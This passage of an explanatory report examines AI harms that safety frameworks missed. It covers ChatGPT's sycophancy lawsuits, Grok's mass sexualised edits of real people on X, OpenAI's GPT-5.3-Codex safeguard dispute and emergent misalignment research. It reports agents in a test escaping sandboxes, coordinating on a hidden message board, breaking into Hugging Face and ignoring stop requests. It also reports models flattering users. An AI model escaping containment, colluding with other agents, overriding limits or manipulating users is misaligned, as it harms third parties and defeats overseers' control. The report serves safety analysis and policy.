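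States have sued too. Florida did so in June 2026 and eight more followed on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to build dependency. Oregon sued in November for at least $2 billion, alleging that OpenAI "deliberately engineered" ChatGPT to hook people, partly through sycophantic responses. OpenAI says the flattery that followed its April update was an unintended side effect. The two accounts partly overlap, because OpenAI deliberately trained the model on what users liked.

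Courts still have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Product liability law generally covers products, not services, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In October 2026, in cases over a mass shooting, OpenAI told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Courts also have to decide whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, and whether Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, applies to text that a model writes.

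An earlier case against another chatbot company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled before the court reached the merits (Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*). Social media cases are a more recent guide. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design, independently of its content, had harmed a child (Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). Meta expects to win on appeal.

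A lawsuit can address a hazard that no framework listed, but only after it has harmed someone. Because foreseeability matters in court, a company that writes down a hazard and does not act on it makes the plaintiffs' case easier, which may discourage developers from writing hazards down.

California has begun to set requirements in advance. Its companion chatbot law, in effect since the start of 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, however capable the model is. In November, the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google under the law, alleging that Gemini had helped her plan a suicide she did not attempt (Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*). The court may first have to decide whether a general assistant like Gemini counts as a companion chatbot.

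## Grok's image editing in January 2026: harm from the deployment context

California's companion chatbot law applies to a type of product, regardless of how capable its model is. The type of product also matters for image editing. A clothes shop's app might let a customer upload her own photograph and see herself in a bikini before buying one. In late December 2025, users of the social network X could edit a photograph of anyone in this way, and the result appeared in public. The two products need much the same capability, but the one on X produced millions of sexualised images in less than two weeks.

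The tool was Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI. Grok was part of X, which Musk also owns.

### How the feature reached X, and how X restricted it

People had used Grok to undress people in images for some time, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), but reportedly did so far more after xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for images and video. The news agency AFP instead traces the complaints to an "edit image" button that appeared just before Christmas and worked on any picture on X (reported in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, dates the launch to 29 December. These may be stages of one rollout.

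A prompt as short as "put her in a bikini" was enough for Grok to produce a sexualised image. Musk joined in at first, reposting generated images of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

X first responded at the start of January, when its Safety account warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning put the responsibility on users and did not change the tool.

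On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the site to paying users. The British prime minister's office said this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service" (The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*). On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers (Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*).

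Politico found that the new block did not cover Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to CNA's October article *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

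### Three million images

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexualised, and each counted something slightly different:

- The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent, and 81 per cent of those people presented as women (Computer Weekly (2026)).
- The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women.
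- CCDH took a sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised images of men, women or children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

CCDH scaled up its sample to reach a total of about three million. If $k$ images in a sample of $n$ have some feature, the estimate for all $N$ images is

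$$\hat{T} = N \times \frac{k}{n}$$

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,300 in total, or one every 41 seconds. A count as small as 101 could easily have been 20 higher or lower by chance, so the plausible range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000, assuming that the sample was random and the classification correct. Chance would move the 3 million figure by only about 30,000 either way, so the gap between it and the 1.8 million figure must come mostly from what each group counted and over how many days.

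None of these figures measures how many images were made without consent. CCDH did not examine the prompts or original photographs, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes, so its total may include pictures that people edited of themselves as a joke. Even if only one image in ten showed someone who had not consented, that would be 300,000 in eleven days. The New York Times found that Grok's output over a few days exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites.

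### What X added to the model

Suppose someone ran the same model on a computer at home, with no connection to X. The table compares the two settings.

| Factor | Grok on X | The same model offline |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone with an account, free until 9 January | Someone who has the model's weights and suitable hardware |
| Ease of use | A button or a one-line request | Installing software, finding a photograph and loading it |
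| Identifiable targets | Photographs already on the site, often with a name attached | Only the photographs that the user collects |
| Audience | Public as soon as Grok posts the image | Nobody, unless the user shares it |
| Scale | Millions of images in under two weeks | As many as one person makes |
| Correction | The company can block a kind of request for everyone | Nobody can withdraw the model |

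Building a version of Grok into X gave it a much wider audience, as the law firm CMS points out in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* (2026). That audience probably also helped create demand, because other users could see from each public image what they could ask for.

The people targeted in Grok's sexualized images included Sweden's deputy prime minister, Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris and a child whose before-school selfie someone had edited (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Someone could have made any of these images at home, but on X the people pictured, and everyone who knew them, could come across the images without looking for them.

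Offline use can also cause harm, since one private image is enough to blackmail a classmate. X does better in the last row of the table because it could restrict Grok within days once it decided to. But X had much less control over images that Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on the site, and Engadget reports that others remained available through their direct URLs after the posts were gone.

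### What xAI's framework covered

xAI had its own frontier safety framework, the *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, which covered malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, it concentrated on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

The framework set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. Neither condition covered image editing, so Grok could have met both and still edited the photographs on X.

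Unlike the known harms from ChatGPT's flattery, this harm might have met the severity bar. If the three million images did an average of about $333 of damage each, the total would reach $1 billion. The framework would still have missed this harm because it counted only damage from weapons and cyberattacks. xAI's acceptable use policy forbade pornographic depictions of real people, but the company had no threshold for them that could stop a release, which makes this an orphan risk in Maynard's sense.

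### Safety as a property of the whole system

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that developers can't make a model safe by working on the model alone. For example, someone who asks a model for a persuasive email may want it for a sales campaign or for a fraud. The model often can't tell which, because the sender can add the malicious part later, such as a link to a fake login page. They concluded that many defences belong outside the model, such as in email filters.

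Consent to an edited photograph raises the same problem. A picture of a woman and a request to put her in a bikini don't show whether she is the shop's customer or a stranger. Developers can build checks for this into a product. The shop's app could require a live photograph, for instance, and X could have limited edits to pictures that users had posted of themselves.

The argument is weaker for sexualised images of children. No product makes such an image acceptable, so a model should always refuse to make one. Missing context also doesn't explain what Reuters found, because its testers told Grok that the people in the pictures had not consented. Better training or filters would have reduced both harms in any product.

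Laura Weidinger and colleagues had already proposed a way to test for context in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They divide evaluation into three layers, which in Grok's case would have raised different questions:

- Capability: what does the system produce when evaluators test it by itself? They could have measured how often Grok agreed to undress someone in a photograph.
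- Human interaction: what happens when people use it? A trial with a few thousand users could have revealed what they did with an edit button on other people's pictures.
- Systemic impact: what happens to society once many people use it? Researchers might study whether women post fewer photographs of themselves, or whether the police can still find real victims among the synthetic ones.

Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing evaluations stayed at the capability layer and dealt with text, leaving images, audio and video poorly covered.

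In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), Weidinger and a wider group of researchers later called for measures that reflect how systems perform in real use, and for evaluators to keep refining them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor broadened their argument into a case for policies that make society more resilient. Some developers now test beyond the first layer. Google DeepMind tested human interaction in manipulation studies with 10,101 people, and OpenAI now reviews what access a model will have, including when only OpenAI employees will use it.

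The systemic layer is the hardest to use as a condition for release, because much of the evidence appears only after millions of people have the product. In Grok's case, a small trial at the second layer would very likely have found the problem without that evidence.

### Investigations in Britain, Europe and elsewhere

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January and continued it after X announced its new restrictions. The regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

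Ofcom's powers also depend on the deployment context. It could investigate the Grok account on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not cover all chatbots. xAI still agreed to block images of real people in revealing clothing in the standalone service as well. Ofcom said on 14 October that xAI had later stopped users in Britain from making or viewing pornographic images with that service.

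By then, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken its duties on illegal content. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X did, it must first send the company a provisional view and let it respond. Ofcom does not appear to have issued a provisional view by early December.

The UK's data protection regulator is separately investigating whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully in developing and deploying Grok. Creating an intimate image of someone without consent, or requesting one, has been a crime in Britain since 6 February, according to Ofcom. The British government planned to ban nudification apps, which remove people's clothes in pictures, through a bill then before Parliament (SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*).

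Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January. Authorities in India and the United States also opened investigations, including one by the state of California.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks from their services. It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, described the case as a test of whether Europe will enforce its existing rules. None of the three annual risk reports X had published under the act mentioned Grok as a possible risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that X should have included Grok in its assessments.

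The Digital Services Act also requires a platform to assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them, and Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar rule for significant changes to a service. A change in the product triggers these duties, so they can apply even when the model has gained no new ability. But they still rely on the company to recognise that the change matters.

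### Was this a failure of foresight?

Anticipating this harm arguably required no foresight. People had used Grok this way before, and competitors such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo had safeguards against intimate images that Grok appeared to lack, according to Taylor Wessing. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its guardrails or never built them, "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that two or three people worked on preventing major harms at Grok for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

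Vergnolle also links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. Whether or not they are right, the speed of the January restrictions suggests that X could have introduced at least some of them before the launch.

The objection is largely right about xAI. People knew about this hazard, and it was unforeseen only in the weak sense that the company's framework omitted it. Only the volume may have been hard to predict, since few people had seen such a tool inside a network this large, but a tenth of that volume would have been reason enough to act.

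Capability triggers are inadequate despite this objection, because a company that wants to release a harmful feature can do so without breaking any promise in a framework of this kind. Adding intimate images to the list might not have helped much either, since the company that chose to launch the feature would also have set the threshold. This supports a rule written by someone other than the developer.

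### The EU ban on non-consensual intimate imagery

Members of the European Parliament called for a ban on AI "nudification" apps in mid-January 2026, and EU negotiators provisionally agreed on one in May (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). The ban became part of the Digital Omnibus, a law of 8 July that amends the EU's AI Act, and has applied since 2 December. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

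Under the law's text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company breaks the ban by putting a system on the market in either of two cases:

1. The system's intended purpose is to produce such material.
2. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

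A person or organisation using a system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

The second case comes close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of safety. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states in its explanatory recitals that the ban concerns releasing a system without adequate protection, and should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to generate images. Safeguards can include filters, training the model to refuse, limits on use and ways to report abuse. Under the recitals, a company that keeps control of its system through a website or platform should do more, which could include following up and reporting cases of misuse. The recitals also explicitly allow clothes-fitting apps that expose no intimate parts.

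The same limit probably excludes many of the pictures that caused the scandal from the ban. The European Parliament and Council exempt realistic, partly nude images of adults that show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. An ordinary "put her in a bikini" edit might therefore not violate the ban, though other laws could still apply. The Commission has published draft guidelines for interpreting the rules and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

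Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their services.

Enforcement has started slowly. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU a day after the ban began (NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026)). In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

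The digital rights network EDRi accepts that the harms are real but thinks legislators rushed the ban. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), it argues that they should have used the AI Act's existing procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. It also points out that companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits.

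## Combined capabilities: GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face breach

Unlike undressing someone in a photograph, breaking into a company's network takes several abilities, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it, moving to the next machine and continuing for days. A model can stay below the threshold for each area and still be dangerous when it combines its abilities. OpenAI had to deal with this risk twice in 2026.

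### The arithmetic of a missed combination

Suppose a harm requires skill at both hacking and long-term planning. Evaluators score each skill from 0 to 1, and the harm becomes possible when the product of the two scores reaches 0.4. The developer's trigger for each skill fires at a score of 0.8.

A model that scores 0.7 on both hacking and planning has a combined score of 0.49, so it can do the harm, but neither trigger fires. A model that scores 0.9 on hacking and 0.1 on planning sets off the hacking trigger even though its combined score is only 0.09.

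The developer could close this gap by lowering both triggers to 0.63, roughly the square root of 0.4. No model could then reach 0.4 without setting off at least one trigger. But the developer would also have to add safeguards to a model that scored 0.65 on one skill and 0.1 on the other, even though it would be far below the danger level. To avoid such false alarms, the developer would have to test the two skills together.

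The number of combinations grows quickly. From $n$ categories, the number of ways to choose $k$ is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

OpenAI's 2025 framework has three tracked categories and five research categories. These eight categories can form 247 combinations of two or more, including 28 pairs and 56 triples. Only three of the pairs consist of two tracked categories. The other 25 include at least one research category, for which OpenAI has set no threshold.

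Many of these combinations are probably harmless, and real skills don't simply multiply. A strong skill can make up for a weak one, or the weakest skill can determine the result. An expert could shorten the list considerably, but only by working out how the skills might fit together, which takes the same foresight as naming a hazard.

In 2023, OpenAI said its commitments applied when the risk in any one category rose, and called this erring on the side of safety. This rule is safer than waiting for all the categories to rise together, but it doesn't help when no category rises far enough to trigger the commitments.

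### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, so the company could not rule it out and treated the model as High as a precaution.

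Under the framework, a High rating requires several protections, including safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research, when OpenAI uses it heavily for its own work. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place at the release. If true, this may have violated SB 53, a California law in force since January that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

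OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework. In a note in the system card, it said it had recently realised that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over a long period. Citing indirect tests and the opinion of OpenAI's own experts, the company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

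There is a reasonable idea behind this. A model that can break into a server but loses track of its plan after an hour is unlikely to sabotage a research programme for months. The trouble is that long-range autonomy was one of OpenAI's research categories and had no threshold. As OpenAI described it, the rule was

$$\text{safeguards required if } C \geq c^{*} \text{ and } L \geq l^{*}$$

where $C$ is cyber capability, $L$ is long-range autonomy, and $c^{*}$ and $l^{*}$ are their thresholds. OpenAI had defined $c^{*}$ but not $l^{*}$. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy, and that it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of work on a computer's command line. No test result could therefore establish that a model had met the second condition. Someone at OpenAI had to decide.

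Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as the company follows the plan and is honest about it.

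Even if OpenAI was right about what it had meant, it applied different standards of proof to the two conditions. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but it treated a lack of evidence of autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards, even though its tests for autonomy were weaker.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios run by the security company Irregular. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely acted covertly but was better at sabotage than any other model Apollo had tested.

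OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would be inadequate as a formal safeguard for internal deployment.

Combining two capabilities in a trigger can strengthen or weaken it. In the example of the two skills at 0.7, testing the pair would add a warning that the separate triggers miss. OpenAI's phrase "in conjunction with" removed a safeguard that, on the critics' reading, High cyber capability alone would have required. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

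### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face five months later, during a test called ExploitGym. The test requires each agent (a model working through a task by itself with software tools) to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

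The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents still rarely gave up. Some discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared service for installing software, which became a message board. The unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those discussed on the board. Agents also exploited previously unknown flaws to reach the internet.

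Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)). Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it.

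According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the Hugging Face workers that process datasets, obtained administrator control of a computing cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained access to limited internal data. By 19 July, agents also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data.

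The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

### How separate agents pooled their work

OpenAI wrote that the message board amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an attack needs $k$ separate discoveries, and each agent has a probability $p$ of making any one of them. If $n$ agents work in isolation, one of them has to make every discovery itself, and the chance that this happens is

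$$P_{\text{isolated}} = 1-(1-p^{k})^{n}$$

If they share everything they find, the discoveries can come from different agents:

$$P_{\text{pooled}} = \left(1-(1-p)^{n}\right)^{k}$$

If success requires three discoveries, and each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making each discovery, isolated agents succeed about once in 830,000 attempts, while agents that pool their discoveries succeed about 34 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and the formulas assume that discoveries are independent and that sharing is perfect. The agents are equally skilled in both cases, so a test of one agent would give the same score for both.

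The real agents did more than share discoveries. While one agent was active, it handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR and Redwood picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with that coordinator. Other agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information. An isolated agent would have had no reason to run these experiments and could not have run some of them.

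Agents also influenced one another's judgement. In one case, an agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Tested alone, that agent might have seemed fairly cautious. But some agents read the board, described what was happening as unethical and left.

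METR and Redwood concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. They added that they could not measure how hard these milestones were without more experiments. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and some of their coordination may have been a distraction. They got in one another's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop.

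OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public products. This suggests that a similar model might have behaved very differently in ChatGPT, but those protections did not help Hugging Face because OpenAI had not applied them to the test.

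### The warnings before the breach

The breach followed two months of smaller incidents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report showed that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the shared service | No response reported |
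| Late May | Agents reached the internet, and an internal team saw an agent using the message board | The warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out the service, and staff found that it had been thoroughly compromised | OpenAI blocked the known routes, which also led to the board being wiped, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
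| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI staff knew on 27 June that agents were communicating through an improvised board, two weeks before the agents ran their first commands at Hugging Face. On 5 July, OpenAI responded to a security problem and fixed the flaws it knew about. OpenAI says the leaders in charge did not understand why the agents' communication mattered. The leaders restarted the tests with the same kind of model, and the agents had a new board within about a day.

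OpenAI also had monitors that could read a model's chain of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well they would detect kinds of behaviour OpenAI had not anticipated.

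Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of the missed warnings. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the days around the attack. METR and Redwood could not examine the May incidents or OpenAI's response. They took no payment and reported that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their findings are therefore good evidence about how the agents cooperated, but not about why OpenAI let the tests continue.

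### What the framework had provided for

OpenAI tracked cyberattack as a risk category and already treated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. Development had to stop if a model reached the next level, Critical. A model could reach it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many such targets.

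Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several critics thought the models had reached the Critical level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston agreed that a plain reading pointed to Critical but noticed a possible loophole. The part of the definition about unknown flaws requires a model to exploit them at "all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level.

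The definition describes what a model can do but leaves open whether hundreds of agents sharing their work count as one model. If they do, an evaluator would have to test groups of agents and decide how large the groups should be. If they don't, a developer could run a thousand agents that are each below the threshold, and no trigger would fire however much they achieved together.

Johnston also returned to the February dispute. The agents had worked for days without human direction, so he asked where the safeguards for long-range autonomy were now. This is a fair question about the July models, but their behavior doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, had the same ability. It is also debatable whether a test counts as the "large-scale internal deployment" that those safeguards were meant to cover.

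That last gap is a problem for any capability trigger. Developers test a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, and they often have to switch off safeguards to get an accurate result. A model dangerous enough to cause harm during the test can do so before the result that would have set off the trigger.

### Had anyone foreseen it?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published by Lewis Hammond and colleagues in February 2025, described this kind of hazard well beforehand. It said groups of AI agents can fail through miscoordination, conflict or collusion, meaning cooperation that people do not want, such as working together to get around a rule. It warned that a group might develop abilities or goals that none of its members has alone, and that security measures designed for single systems might not hold against several working together.

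This was seventeen months before the breach and two months before OpenAI published the framework in force when the breach happened. None of that framework's eight categories concerns groups of agents.

OpenAI had come close to describing the hazard. It wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that a model with high cyber ability, long-range autonomy and a propensity to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems could plausibly succeed in doing so. This description covers three elements of the hazard but omits cooperation between agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated.

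The details were harder to predict. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and now thinks this taught some of them to look for partners even when the tool was switched off. It found rare examples of this in its training records only when it searched them after the breach. OpenAI attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

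"Unexpected" reasonably describes the situation in early May. It is a much less convincing description of the situation at the end of June, when staff had traced an alert to the message board. The general hazard was known but missing from the list. OpenAI could have found the particular form it took through research, and partly did find it before the harm.

### Testing the whole task

A developer can test a complete task instead of testing every pair of skills. The UK AI Security Institute has a simulated attack on a company's network that takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking control of it. A model has to combine whatever skills the attack needs, so evaluators don't have to decide in advance which combination matters.

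A test like this can reveal a change that is hard to see in the individual steps. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step and can't retry, its chance of completing all 32 is $0.95^{32}$, or about 19 per cent. If the chance for each step rises to 99 per cent, the chance of completing all 32 rises to about 72 per cent.

OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.3-Codex show something similar. The model did no better than its predecessor on a set of hacking puzzles, and only slightly better on a test of exploiting flaws in websites, where it scored 90 per cent and its predecessor 87. But on OpenAI's Cyber Range, which simulates complete attacks on a network, it passed 12 of 15 scenarios while its predecessor passed eight. Someone who looked only at the first two tests would have missed most of the improvement.

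This addresses the problem of two skills at 0.7 well if evaluators choose the right task, but they still have to imagine the harm before they can simulate it. Even two tests of complete cyberattacks can give opposite impressions of a model's ability. The same model passed 80 per cent of OpenAI's scenarios and solved none of Irregular's.

The simulations are also easier than real attacks in some ways. OpenAI says its range lacks the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, and the clutter of a network that people use. A pass may therefore overstate what a model could do in a real attack. A failure can understate it if the evaluators test one agent and an attacker would run a thousand that share their discoveries.

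A related risk, which OpenAI lists as "under-studied", is that someone could split a complex attack into many small requests that each look harmless, then combine the answers themselves or have a second model do it. A test in which one model carries out the whole attack measures that model's ability, but not whether the developer's filters would notice the separate requests.

Tests of this kind also usually instruct the model to attack something. A high score shows that it can, but the agents in July attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Testing whether a model will do this requires a setting with something valuable outside the assigned task and an apparent way to reach it, which makes containment more important. By February, OpenAI had seen a mild version of the problem in two of its Cyber Range scenarios, where GPT-5.3-Codex reached the goal through a weakness OpenAI had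 accidentally left in the test. In one of them, the model kept trying similar methods after OpenAI had fixed the weakness.

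## Emergent misalignment: a hazard researchers found by accident

Researchers had warned about groups of AI agents well before the Hugging Face breach, but nobody seems to have given a comparable warning about emergent misalignment. This occurs when training a language model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025 and published a fuller account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in *Nature* in January 2026.

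### The insecure code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code, and the answer was insecure code with no comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks it had not seen.

The researchers asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and were surprised by the answers. Some contained claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, or harmful and illegal advice. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a newer model.

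Betley and colleagues then varied the training data to find out what caused the effect:

| Training data | Misalignment on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | Yes |
| Secure code | Nothing similar |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for teaching | Nothing similar |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Nothing similar |
| Insecure code only when a trigger word appears | Only when the trigger appears |
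| Number sequences from a model told to be evil, with that instruction removed | Yes, most strongly when the question resembles the training data |
| Number sequences from an ordinary model | None or almost none |

The third row is the most informative because the model learned to write the same flawed code without becoming broadly malicious. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the training data matters, as well as its content. The fourth row shows that the effect differs from jailbreaking. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they could have passed a standard refusal test.

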